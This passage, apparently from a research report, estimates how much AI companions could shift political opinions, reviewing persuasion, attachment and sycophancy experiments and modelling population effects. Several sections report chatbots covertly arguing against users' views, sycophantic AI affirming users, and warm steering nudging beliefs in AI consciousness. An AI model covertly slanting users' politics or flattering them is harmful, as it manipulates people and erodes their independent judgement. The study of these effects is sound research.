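Signing a petition is easy, and these effects may not last or carry over to harder actions. In the expert comparison, AI persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. When the same people received another £1 four and a half months later, the researchers detected no remaining effect.

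### How the figures translate to everyday talk

**Paid participants.** Payment makes the figures too high, because participants are paid for attention that a user at home may not give, especially to a long political answer. People who join online studies about AI may also be more open to it than others, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay but stayed for seven on average, so boredom was less of a problem than one might expect.

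**Instructions to persuade** also make the figures too high, probably by more than anything else. An ordinary chatbot may have a slant, but it seldom argues one side for ten minutes. When GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 claims in a conversation, while the reply about landlords in the tenant's case contains perhaps two.

A smaller effect works in the other direction, because people who know that someone wants to persuade them may resist. It is unclear how many participants knew. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) states that participants in the election experiments knew the AI's aim. But according to the study's supplement, the American participants were told beforehand that the AI was neutral and learned its purpose only afterward. If they believed it was neutral, they were about as unguarded as the tenant.

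**An assigned topic.** Assigning the topic probably also makes the figures too high. Researchers often choose issues on which opinions can still change, and a chatbot assigned to one side often has to argue against what the participant thinks. In everyday talk, people raise subjects they already have views on, and chatbots tend to agree with them. Lin and colleagues found smaller shifts among people who were more involved in politics. But someone who urgently needs to understand a new problem, such as a first eviction notice, may take an explanation more seriously than a participant given a random topic.

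The participants had no prior relationship with the AI. If trust makes people more receptive, the figures are too low for companions. The human persuaders in the expert comparison were also all strangers, and friends might have done better, according to the paper. But familiarity could also make an AI less persuasive, if a user has caught it in mistakes or has got used to ignoring its opinions.

The headline figures come from opinions measured minutes after the conversation. Most of that immediate shift fades, so the figures are too high as a measure of lasting change. If an average shift of 9.4 points faded as much as the one-month results suggest, between 3 and 4 points would remain. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, although that would hardly explain an effect that remained after several months.

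## Whether attachment and repeated contact make an AI more persuasive

Researchers have not established whether people's political views become easier to change once they feel attached to an AI. A warm manner makes people feel closer to a chatbot, and chatbots can change opinions, but researchers have mostly studied these effects separately. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute with nearly 100,000 participants, and treats persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities. The few experiments that study both together give little reason to think warmth by itself makes an argument more convincing.

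A bond could still make the chatbot's remark about landlords more influential. If the tenant likes the chatbot, she may tell it more about herself, which lets it fit its explanation to her life. She may trust it more and check its claims less. Or she may just talk to it more often, and hear about landlords thirty times instead of once.

If an AI's influence comes from what users disclose to it, limiting what it remembers would reduce the risk. If the influence comes from repetition, a slanted chatbot could gradually shift the views of someone who uses it every day, even if it is cold and remembers nothing.

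### A month of weekday conversations

The largest experiment on attachment to AI is the trial by Kirk and colleagues, who varied how strongly a model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internal workings outsiders can modify. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers they could add to these lists to make the replies friendlier and more self-revealing, or subtract to make them more formal and detached.

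A multiplier with five settings controlled the strength of the steering, from −1 (most distant) through 0 (the model's normal behavior) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). Written instructions can also make a model warm, but users can get the model to stop following them. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model hardly changed.

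The study enrolled 2,028 British adults to talk with an assigned model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who began, 91% reached the final session. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five settings, a model with or without memory of earlier conversations, and a type of topic. Half discussed their own wellbeing, careers or relationships, and half debated British policy. Each day, participants chose a subject from a list of 25. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

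The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two distant ones, and personal topics with political ones. All outcomes are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking rather than distant AI | Personal rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in disclosing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
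| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) | −4.3 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Warmth had a large effect on how people felt about the AI but a small one on what they told it and whether they relied on it. People were already willing to confide, with an average disclosure score of 68 across all conditions. The topic affected disclosure and reliance more than warmth did. Over the month, the gap between personal and political conversations grew from 4 points to 9 for disclosure and from 7 to 10 for reliance. Part of the reliance gap may exist because the reliance questions were about whether people had acted on the AI's advice, and people have few chances to act on advice from a debate about national policy.

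Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the moderate warmth setting of +0.5, and the warmest model put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model behaved like theirs at a setting of 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

Memory made surprisingly little difference. Participants noticed it, rating the model with memory 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember them and the model without it 33. But they didn't like the model with memory more or find it more helpful, and they rated it only 3 points higher for seeming like a friend. A month may be too short to test memory properly, because the model worked from summaries of about twenty short conversations, while a companion could draw on years of them.

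Kirk and colleagues measured political attitudes, but their paper doesn't report the results. Participants rated their support for a policy, and how informed they felt, before and after each conversation in which the AI argued for it. They also took part in weekly tests of whether the AI could change their moral judgments or persuade them to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers are reserving the moral and charity results for a separate paper. The results reported so far show that warmth deepens attachment, but not whether attachment makes people easier to persuade.

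About 1,000 people were assigned to political topics, spread across the five settings, so their ratings of policy support could show whether a warmer AI moved opinions further and whether its effect grew or shrank over the month. The ratings would be weaker evidence about repetition, because participants could choose a different policy each day. The AI also argued openly for one side, unlike the tenant's chatbot.

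In one reported result, people who had talked with a relationship-seeking AI were, after a month, 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are actually conscious than those who had talked with a distant one. In the single-session trial, the difference was only 0.9 points, small enough to be due to chance. Consciousness wasn't among the assigned topics, so the AI's manner seems to have changed a general belief without any argument for it.

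This resembles the tenant's case more than most persuasion experiments do, but imperfectly. An AI that talks as if it had feelings gives people a reason, though a poor one, to think that AI has feelings, but its warmth is not evidence about what causes high rents. The result also doesn't prove that repetition was responsible, because the single-session group answered a month after their only conversation, and a change in their beliefs could have faded by then.

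### Warmth and tailoring in persuasion experiments

If attachment worked mainly by making arguments more convincing, a warm, personal assistant should persuade better than a plain one. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang tested this with 407 people in Britain in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). Participants read about a fictional city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

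Every participant's assistant had the same counterarguments. For some participants, it added greetings, praise and emojis. For others, it explained the arguments through their job, studies or hobbies, so a gardener might read about flood barriers in terms of drainage. The rest got both or neither.

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring made it about 7 points less persuasive, but the assistant with both was roughly as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise or personal references may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that the extra words diluted the arguments. References to someone's hobbies may also have seemed odd from an otherwise neutral assistant, which would explain why tailoring didn't make the warm assistant less persuasive.

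None of this affected people's decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking with the assistant. The assistant was influential however it spoke, much as the chatbots in the previous section changed opinions without having information about their users.

People who trusted the assistant's competence more had lost more confidence in the experts, while those who felt more emotional trust had lost less. This could mean that feeling comfortable with an AI doesn't make its arguments more convincing. But the two kinds of trust were strongly correlated, so their separate effects are hard to estimate, and the researchers measured both after the decision. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed trust.

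Emoji from an unfamiliar assistant are a poor substitute for attachment, since participants had no reason to care about Harborview or expect to talk to the assistant again. The experiment does show that making an AI sound friendly isn't enough to make it more persuasive, and it is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that tailoring adds little. Disclosure may therefore matter more because it gives an AI occasions to make arguments than because it helps the AI adjust them. For example, the chatbot can explain high rents to the tenant only because she mentioned her own.

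Companion-like behavior can also lower trust. For *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot showed one of 13 companion-like behaviors, such as validating the user's feelings, claiming emotions of its own or using terms of endearment. First 628 Americans, and then 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, read and rated conversations with and without these behaviors.

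In both studies, readers liked the companion-like chatbots less and trusted their competence less. The effects were stronger among women and older people. But the readers were judging a stranger's conversation, and a term of endearment that comforts a lonely user may embarrass someone else who reads it. Kirk and colleagues' participants, who talked to the AI themselves, found a relationship-seeking AI more engaging from the first day. The simulated conversations also contained a great deal of companion-like behavior by design, and Kirk and colleagues found that very strong relationship-seeking puts people off too.

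People who use an AI as a companion are probably less bothered by such behavior, since they chose to keep using it. An average across the public may therefore underestimate how much these users trust a warm AI, even if it is accurate for people who have never wanted an AI companion.

### Why repeated conversations may add up, level off or backfire

Suppose one slanted conversation moves the tenant by 1 point, and 38% of that shift remains a month later, in line with Hackenburg and colleagues' results. If she has one such conversation a month, most of each shift fades before the next, and the total never exceeds about 1.6 points. If she has one a week and the shifts fade at the same rate, the total could reach about 5 points. How often she hears the slant could therefore matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

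The real total could be higher if part of each shift never fades, because later conversations would then keep adding to it. It could also be much lower, since the calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. By then the tenant has heard the argument about landlords and may already agree with it as much as she ever will. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found a similar pattern within single conversations, where people changed their stance less often as the exchange went on and mostly kept the same stance from about the 21st turn. A new conversation on another day might start the process again, especially if the AI makes a new argument or the tenant's rent has gone up again.

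Repetition may even make an AI less persuasive, because a user who hears the same explanation for every problem may suspect a bias and discount the explanation even when it is right. The appeal of an AI's manner also fades somewhat with familiarity. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking AI was 11 points more engaging than the distant one in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Ratings of its helpfulness stayed stable, so people seem to have got used to its manner without valuing its information any less.

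Evidence from repeated conversations about public issues gives only a partial answer. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analyzed conversations from *Talk2AI*, in which each participant talked with an AI about one subject once a week for four weeks: climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated how strongly they still held their original arguments and how much the AI had changed their views.

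Most people who began with strong convictions kept them for all four weeks. They reported more change in their views than appeared in their convictions, perhaps because a conversation can add a qualification or a new fact without overturning a position. People who trusted AI more before a conversation reported more change after it. This fits the idea that trust makes people more receptive, but people who trust AI may also be more willing to credit it with changing their views.

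The paper's title claims more than this design can support. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how participants' answers would have changed without the AI. The models had no side to argue for, and a hidden instruction told them to point out fallacies in the user's first message. The website also suggested ways for users to challenge the AI. Defending a position against a critic for four weeks may strengthen a user's belief in it, and few people use a companion that way. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

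A trial closer to ordinary companionship found that the bond with an AI can grow, but didn't report on politics. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. Some had a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, and others had a neutral one that offered several perspectives. The trial had 1,364 participants, including a group with no AI.

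Participants with either AI felt slightly more understood as the weeks went by, even though neither AI remembered earlier conversations. The increase was steeper with the sycophantic AI. Participants with that AI also reported stronger intentions to follow its advice, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the feeling of being understood fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with a more relationship-seeking AI. The difference may come from the models, or from talking every weekday rather than every other day. Sycophancy probably doesn't explain all of it, because the feeling also grew with Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral AI. Closeness may therefore not keep growing the longer someone uses a companion.

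A bond may also increase influence less directly. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had just discussed a problem with the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough. A tenant who feels that way about her rent might not raise it with the friend who would have blamed building rules. The AI's explanation would then go unchallenged, even if it was no more persuasive than before. Over the three weeks, however, people with the sycophantic AI spent as much time with others as those with the neutral one, so any such effect would have to come from what they talked about with them.

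### How to measure slow changes

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that tests of a single conversation can miss persuasion that builds over many, because each step may be too small to notice. They compare three ways to study it. Randomized trials can identify causes, but participants have to talk on a schedule and know researchers are watching. Field studies follow people who use AI for their own reasons, which is more natural but makes it harder to rule out other causes. Simulated users can hold thousands of long conversations cheaply, but a simulation can't establish how real people would change their minds.

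The randomized trials that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted three to twelve weeks and focused on matters such as loneliness, intimacy and dependence. Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to collect conversations over much longer periods, along with established questionnaires, including ones about political and moral values. They also propose estimating users' attitudes directly from their messages to the AI, which could reveal gradual change without weekly surveys. They warn that such estimates are only rough unless researchers check them carefully.

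For political opinions, that check would have to account for imitation. If the tenant starts writing about "corporate landlords" after her chatbot has used the phrase for a month, she may have adopted its view or only its vocabulary. A survey she answers away from the chatbot would help distinguish the two.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on companions and politics would need people who already have a bond with an AI, because researchers can't reproduce a year of confiding in a one-month study. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, an undated research proposal, comes closest to that length. Some participants would have free use of a chatbot for six months, others would have the same chatbot instructed to present several perspectives, and a comparison group would have no access to it. This would test the effect of using AI in general, but it wouldn't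 isolate the effect of a bond.

A better design would recruit renters who already confide in a chatbot and let them keep talking to it as usual. The researchers would randomly vary only what the AI says when housing comes up, and keep every statement accurate. The AI would mention landlords to some participants, building rules to others, and both to a control group. It wouldn't need an instruction to persuade, since *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with an AI shifted opinions without one.

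The researchers could isolate the bond's effect by having half the participants hear the slanted explanations from their familiar companion and half from a new assistant they also agree to use. Both groups would confide in AI, so a difference between them couldn't come from the kind of person who forms such bonds. The new assistant would have to be as capable as the companion and raise the subject as often. It would also have to be as agreeable, because Kirk and colleagues found that making a model more relationship-seeking also makes it more sycophantic.

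To test the effect of repetition, some participants could hear the slant only the first time housing came up, and others every time. The researchers could survey them before the start, after one, three and six months, and again some months after the slant ended, to see whether the effect grew, leveled off or reversed. Questions about unrelated policies would help disguise the study's purpose. The researchers should also record actions such as signing a petition, since *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that changes in opinion don't predict changes in behavior.

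Such an experiment would have to be large. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, and people's answers six months apart correlate at 0.8, groups of 250 would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 4 points. The six-month proposal plans for groups of roughly that size, with 600 to 900 people split into three groups. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 3,500 people per group. If two opposite slants each shifted opinions by 1 point, the groups would differ by 2 points, which would take only about 900 people per group to detect. Testing whether the familiar companion has a larger effect than the new assistant would take considerably more people.

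Participants would also drop out, and some groups would do so more than others. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study of AI-assisted political argument, 34% of participants left between the first and second sessions, with women and Republicans more likely to leave. Kirk and colleagues kept far more of their participants by paying an hourly wage and bonuses, but payment and a schedule would make the conversations less like ordinary ones. A trial inside people's own chatbot could avoid the schedule, but the company that runs the chatbot would have to cooperate.

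The hardest problem is consent, because researchers would be slanting what participants hear from an AI they confide in, for months, on a subject that affects their vote. Researchers could tell participants beforehand that the AI may emphasize different accurate explanations of public issues, without saying which, and explain everything at the end. That warning might make participants more guarded than the tenant is, so the experiment would probably underestimate how much a companion influences users who haven't been warned.

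## An estimate of how far the influence could reach

If AI companions talk about politics as rarely and casually as they seem to now, they probably shift a country's average opinion on any one issue by a small fraction of a point on a scale of 0 to 100. This estimate comes from multiplying three quantities:

*average population shift = share of people exposed × net lean × lasting shift in a user*

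People are exposed if they confide in an AI that sometimes talks with them about the issue. Net lean is the share of those conversations that favor one side minus the share that favor the other. If the AI blames landlords for high rents in 80 of 100 conversations and building rules in the other 20, the net lean is 60%. The lasting shift is how far a user's opinion would move over many months if every conversation favored the same side.

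### A ceiling for everyday talk

Suppose an AI companion blames landlords in one conversation a month with each user, each conversation moves the user 3 points toward rent control, and 40% of any shift survives each month. The first conversation moves the user 3 points. A month later 1.2 points are left, and the second conversation brings the total to 4.2. The third brings it to 4.7, and the total approaches 3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 5 points, where the user loses 3 points each month and gains 3 from the next conversation. If 27% of adults had such a companion, the average shift across all adults would be 0.27 × 5 = 1.35 points.

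The estimate uses the Imagining the Digital Future Center's broad count of companion users, 27%. Using the 10% of adults who told Pew they use chatbots for emotional support or advice instead lowers the result from 1.35 points to 0.5. The 40% of the effect assumed to remain after a month comes from a follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. The 3-point effect of each monthly talk is a guess, set at about a third of the 9.4 points chatbots achieved on policy issues when told to persuade. If every monthly talk were a full persuasion attempt with that 9.4-point effect, the population would move 4.2 points, so 1.35 points is a ceiling only for everyday talk.

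Even for everyday talk, the shift peaks at 5 points just after a conversation and falls to 2 points just before the next one. Users would have these conversations on different days, so the population average on any given day would be closer to 0.9 points than 1.35.

The calculation assumes that shifts add up in full, that they fade at a steady rate, and that the AI always argues one side of one issue. Research on partisan news casts doubt on the first assumption. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) describe one earlier experiment in which a second set of like-minded editorials added less than the first, and other work in which repetition added nothing. Their own experiment began with 7,393 Americans and gave some of them articles about legalizing marijuana in two successive weeks, but they concluded that reliably testing whether effects accumulate would take an unrealistic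 number of participants. If later conversations only restored what had faded, a user would never move more than 3 points, and the ceiling would drop to 0.81.

The assumption of steady fading probably makes the ceiling too low. If 40% of a shift carried over from each month to the next, only 1% would be left after five months. But in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, about 15% of the original shift remained after 5 to 10 months. Shifts seem to fade quickly at first and then slowly. If 15% of every shift never faded and the effects of the talks still added up in full, a user would be about 9 points from their starting position after a year of monthly talks, and still moving further away.

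An ordinary companion is unlikely to argue the same side every time. A user who hears an argument about landlords in March and an opposing one about building rules in April may end up with roughly the views she started with. Baum and colleagues cite research in which opposing arguments canceled each other's effects.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A field experiment tested more directly how far a user's views would move. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was doing this. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

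Eight weeks of covert arguing shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier rent control example, the covert chatbot moved people by about 0.85 points and the open conversation by 9. The 9-point shift is close to Hackenburg and colleagues' average of 9.4, so the participants don't seem to have been unusually hard to persuade.

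The ceiling assumes a shift of 4.2 points after two monthly talks, about five times what Kalla found after eight weeks. If the lasting shift is 0.85 points instead of 5 and the other inputs stay the same, the estimated shift across the population falls from 1.35 points to 0.23.

An effect of 0.034 standard deviations is hard to measure precisely, even with 3,160 people. If the three groups were equal in size and people's answers before and after correlated at 0.8, the margin of error would be about 0.05 standard deviations. The true effect could then be zero or as large as 2 points on the rent control scale.

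The result also doesn't explain why the covert chatbot had so little effect. The topic may seldom have come up, or people may have skipped the chatbot's remarks to get to what they had asked for. Kalla also didn't test the effect of a bond with the chatbot, since participants used one built for the study rather than one they had confided in for a year. The experiment resembles the tenant's situation in other ways, because the slant appeared during ordinary use and nobody told participants about it.

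### Low, middle and high cases

Ordinary companions aren't instructed to argue against their users, and most political messages to chatbots ask for practical help. The three cases below therefore use smaller numbers than the ceiling. The lasting shift is the number of slanted talks per month, times the shift per talk, divided by 0.6 (the share of a shift that fades each month). Like the ceiling, this is the shift at its peak, which is about 50% higher than the average.

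| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults exposed (surveys) | 4% | 10% | 27% |
| Slanted talks on the issue (guess) | 1 a year | 1 every 3 months | 1 a month |
| Shift per talk, in points (guess) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Lasting shift in a user, in points | 0.07 | 0.56 | 3.3 |
| Net lean (guess) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| **Average population shift, in points** | **0.0003** | **0.02** | **0.5** |

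The exposure figures are Pew's shares for companionship and for emotional support or advice, and the Imagining the Digital Future Center's broader count. The middle case uses a lasting shift somewhat below Kalla's 0.85 points because ordinary replies aren't meant to persuade. The high case uses almost four times Kalla's figure because people may take a trusted companion's remarks more seriously.

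The estimate depends most on how often the issue comes up, because that input is the most uncertain. With the other inputs held at their middle values, the result is 0.004 points if the issue comes up once a year and 0.05 if it comes up once a month. Varying each of the other inputs alone across its range gives 0.007 to 0.045 points for the share of people exposed, 0.006 to 0.03 for the net lean, and 0.008 to 0.03 for the shift per conversation.

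At the rate in Zu's largest collection of logs, someone who talks to a chatbot every day has about one political conversation a month, counting all political subjects. One slanted talk on a single issue every three months is therefore a high guess, unless the AI often brings up politics itself. If someone discusses a personal problem with an AI every weekday, and one reply in 20 contains a slanted political explanation, that would add about one slanted talk a month. Those explanations would still be spread over rent, medical bills, policing and the person's other worries.

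Net lean is also a special case because opposite slants can cancel out, making the result zero no matter how often the issue comes up.

A small average shift can still matter in a close vote. If opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the public is evenly divided, moving the average by 1 point changes support by about 1.6 percentage points. At the ceiling, support for rent control would rise from 50% to about 52%. In the high case, it would rise by almost 1 percentage point, or more than 2 million of the roughly 260 million American adults. In the middle case, it would rise by 0.03 percentage points, or about 70,000 people.

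Large changes among a few people can also be hard to see in an average. By the calculation in the previous section, the 4% of adults who use chatbots for companionship could move about 5 points if they heard the same slant every week. The national average would then move only 0.2 points, which a national opinion poll would be unlikely to detect.

### A check against husbands and wives

The data on New Zealand couples give a rough idea of whether these figures are plausible. A rise of 1 point in one partner's support for a party, on a scale of 1 to 7, equals about 17 points on a scale of 0 to 100. For most parties, about a tenth of that rise, or 1.7 points, passed to the other partner a year later. Across all six parties, the figure ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points.

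The middle case assumes that a companion moves its user by 0.56 points, about a third of the typical figure for partners, which seems reasonable for an AI that brings up an issue four times a year. In the high case, the companion moves its user by 3.3 points, about twice the effect of a partner whose own view has risen by 1 point on the seven-point scale. The ceiling of 5 points is close to the 6 points that a wife would eventually move if her husband's support rose by a third of the scale and stayed there. Few chatbots are likely to influence their users' politics that much.

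The two figures use the same units but measure slightly different things. The couples rated parties, which people probably judge differently from a single policy, and one partner influenced the other after changing their own view. Jennings and Stoker's estimate for American couples was also about four times as large, at 39 points for every 100 points of difference. It covered nine years, so either influence builds up over a long relationship or the estimate includes changes that had other causes.

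The formula counts only users, and the couples also suggest how much that leaves out. A tenant who comes to blame landlords may slightly shift her husband's view too. If every user had a partner without an AI companion, and a tenth of each user's shift passed to that partner, the population figure would rise by about a tenth.

### Whether companions solve the problem of attention

Campaigns have trouble getting people to talk to a chatbot. Most experiments measure only whether people accept a message, because researchers pay participants to receive it. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues estimated the combined cost to a campaign of getting people to talk to a chatbot and persuading them.

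The researchers first recruited people with ads on Meta's platforms. Spending about $200 produced 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. Offering people $1 for a conversation lowered the cost per conversation from $3.68 to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for pay, lowered it to $2.39. In their first experiment, support for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants was still about 5 percentage points higher a month after the chatbot conversation. They estimated that winning over one person would cost $48 to $74, assuming the effect was the same outside the experiment.

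For conventional advertising, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which reduced their estimate of the video's lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. At $50 per 1,000 views, that comes to $100 for each person persuaded.

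The chatbots' price advantage depends on that choice. With the median answer of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per person won over. Chen and colleagues also kept the chatbots' effect at its full experimental size, though they acknowledged that paid participants may be easier to persuade than the people who answered their advertisements. If the chatbots' effect also shrank to 14%, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per person won over. The cost figures are therefore weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

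The recruitment figures are stronger evidence, because they record what people did. The advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them, fewer than 1 in 100, had a conversation of at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would produce 1.1 million such conversations and win over more than 57,000 people.

Campaigns also had trouble getting voters to engage with chatbots in the 2026 midterm elections. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, citing CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbots' text messages. As further evidence that AI persuasion failed, Tadepalli cites the fact that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. This evidence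 is much weaker, since many other things influenced voters that year and an AI-generated advertisement is not a conversation.

Simon (2026) concludes from such results, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, that being persuasive is the easy part and getting attention is the difficult one. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* similarly argues that some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than average.

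AI companions have the attention that campaigns lack. If 10% of American adults confide in an AI, that is about 26 million people, compared with the 1.1 million conversations that advertising to half the country might produce. Users or the company also pay for the conversations. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form one-sided bonds with them, though the evidence for this is limited so far.

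But people who pay attention to a companion won't necessarily pay attention to a political argument. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news even when AI use is widespread. The tenant opens the app to talk about her budget, and if the chatbot lectures her on housing policy for ten minutes, she can change the subject or close the app. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger because chatbots can't make their users sit through open persuasion. A companion can still slip in a remark, but remarks had less than a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

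A tiny effect on many people can outweigh a big effect on a few. If a covert slant raised support among those 26 million people by the 1 percentage point found in Kalla's experiment, it would gain 260,000 supporters, more than four times what Chen and colleagues expected from advertising a chatbot to half the country. Companions make it much easier to reach people, but do little to keep their attention on politics.

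### What people would otherwise have heard

The size of all these effects depends on what the slanted companion is compared with. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that AI's effect on society should be judged against what people would have done without the chatbot. He cites an experiment in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to apologize after a quarrel. The comparison group also talked with an AI, which in one version was told to treat the user's behavior as morally unacceptable. Without a chatbot, most people would have complained to a spouse or friend, who might have taken their side even more readily than the sycophantic AI did.

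Research on how people get information suggests the same thing. In one study that Tappin describes, people who asked ChatGPT about crime rates and vaccine safety ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked up nothing, but not detectably more accurate than people who searched the web.

The formula assumes that someone who didn't talk to a companion would have talked to no one instead. Suppose the tenant's companion would move her 0.6 points toward rent control. If she would otherwise have complained to a friend who also blames landlords and would have moved her just as far, the companion makes no difference. If the friend would have moved her 0.6 points the other way, the companion makes a difference of 1.2 points. Most of the public already blames landlords and developers, so an AI that does the same mostly repeats what she would have heard anyway.

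Kalla's control group used an unmodified chatbot, so the experiment estimates the effect of a company secretly slanting an AI that people already use. It doesn't estimate how people's views would differ if they had no AI to talk to. To study that, Tappin suggests borrowing methods from social media research, such as paying people to stop using a chatbot for a while or asking them to keep diaries of how they spend their time.

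Even those methods would describe only the present, because widespread use of AI changes the alternatives to it too. As Tappin points out, the friend the tenant would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot. That friend's views on rent may also come partly from the same AI.

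## Whether shared AI companions make political views more alike

Unlike spouses and friends, who pull people toward many different positions, a widely used AI can pull millions of users toward the same one. This could narrow the spread of views across a population, even if the AI has only a slight effect on each user.

Agreement between spouses can only partly narrow the spread of opinion across a country. Suppose opinions on rent control have a standard deviation of 25 points, and every couple discusses the issue until they agree completely. Each couple would settle near its own midpoint, perhaps 30 in one home and 75 next door. If spouses' opinions already correlate at 0.83, the average that Iyengar and colleagues found for policy issues, the standard deviation would fall by only about 4%. If couples had formed at random, it would fall by 29%, with no further narrowing once every couple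 agreed.

### A simple model of a shared partner

An AI that gives all its users similar answers has no such stopping point in the simplest model of opinion change:

*x(t+1) = (1 − a)·x(t) + a·m*

Here *x(t)* is a user's opinion in month *t*, *m* is the position that the AI's answers favor, and *a* is the share of the distance to *m* that the user covers each month. If *m* is 60 and *a* is 0.02, a user at 20 moves to 20.8 in the first month and a user at 90 moves to 89.4. The gap between any two users shrinks by 2% every month, so the spread of views falls by about 22% after a year (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78) and 70% after five years. If *m* equaled the average opinion, polls that report only averages would show no change.

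A value of 0.02 is probably too high for today's companions. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of covert arguing moved people by about 0.85 points. If they started 40 points from the chatbot's position, that implies an *a* of about 0.01. Ordinary companions also don't try to persuade. The 22% fall in spread applies only to users. If 10% of adults had such a companion and *m* was near the national average, the spread across all adults would fall by about 2% in a year.

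Models of this kind also predict more agreement than real societies show. In the DeGroot model, people repeatedly average their own opinion with those of the people they know. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) notes that under fairly mild assumptions everyone ends up with the same opinion.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds people's attachment to their starting views. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, describes these as innate opinions that stay fixed while the opinions people express change. With an AI as the only outside influence, the equation becomes:

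*x(t+1) = (1 − a − b)·x(t) + a·m + b·x(0)*

The new term pulls the user back toward the starting view, *x(0)*, with strength *b*. The user's view stops moving where the two pulls balance, at *(a·m + b·x(0)) / (a + b)*. If *a* and *b* are equal, that point is halfway between the starting view and *m*. Two users who began 40 points apart would end up 20 points apart, however many years they kept talking to the same AI. The table shows how far the spread among users falls when *a* is 0.02.

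| Pull back to the starting view (*b*) | After 1 year | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 70% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 19% | 46% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The last row uses the previous section's assumption that 40% of any shift survives each month. At that rate, if the assumption is right, a shared AI would hardly narrow the spread of views. The narrowing would be greater if part of each shift never fades, as the longest follow-up of AI persuasion suggests. AI may also influence people's starting views. Someone who first hears about rent control from a chatbot at 16 may begin with a view that already reflects *m*.

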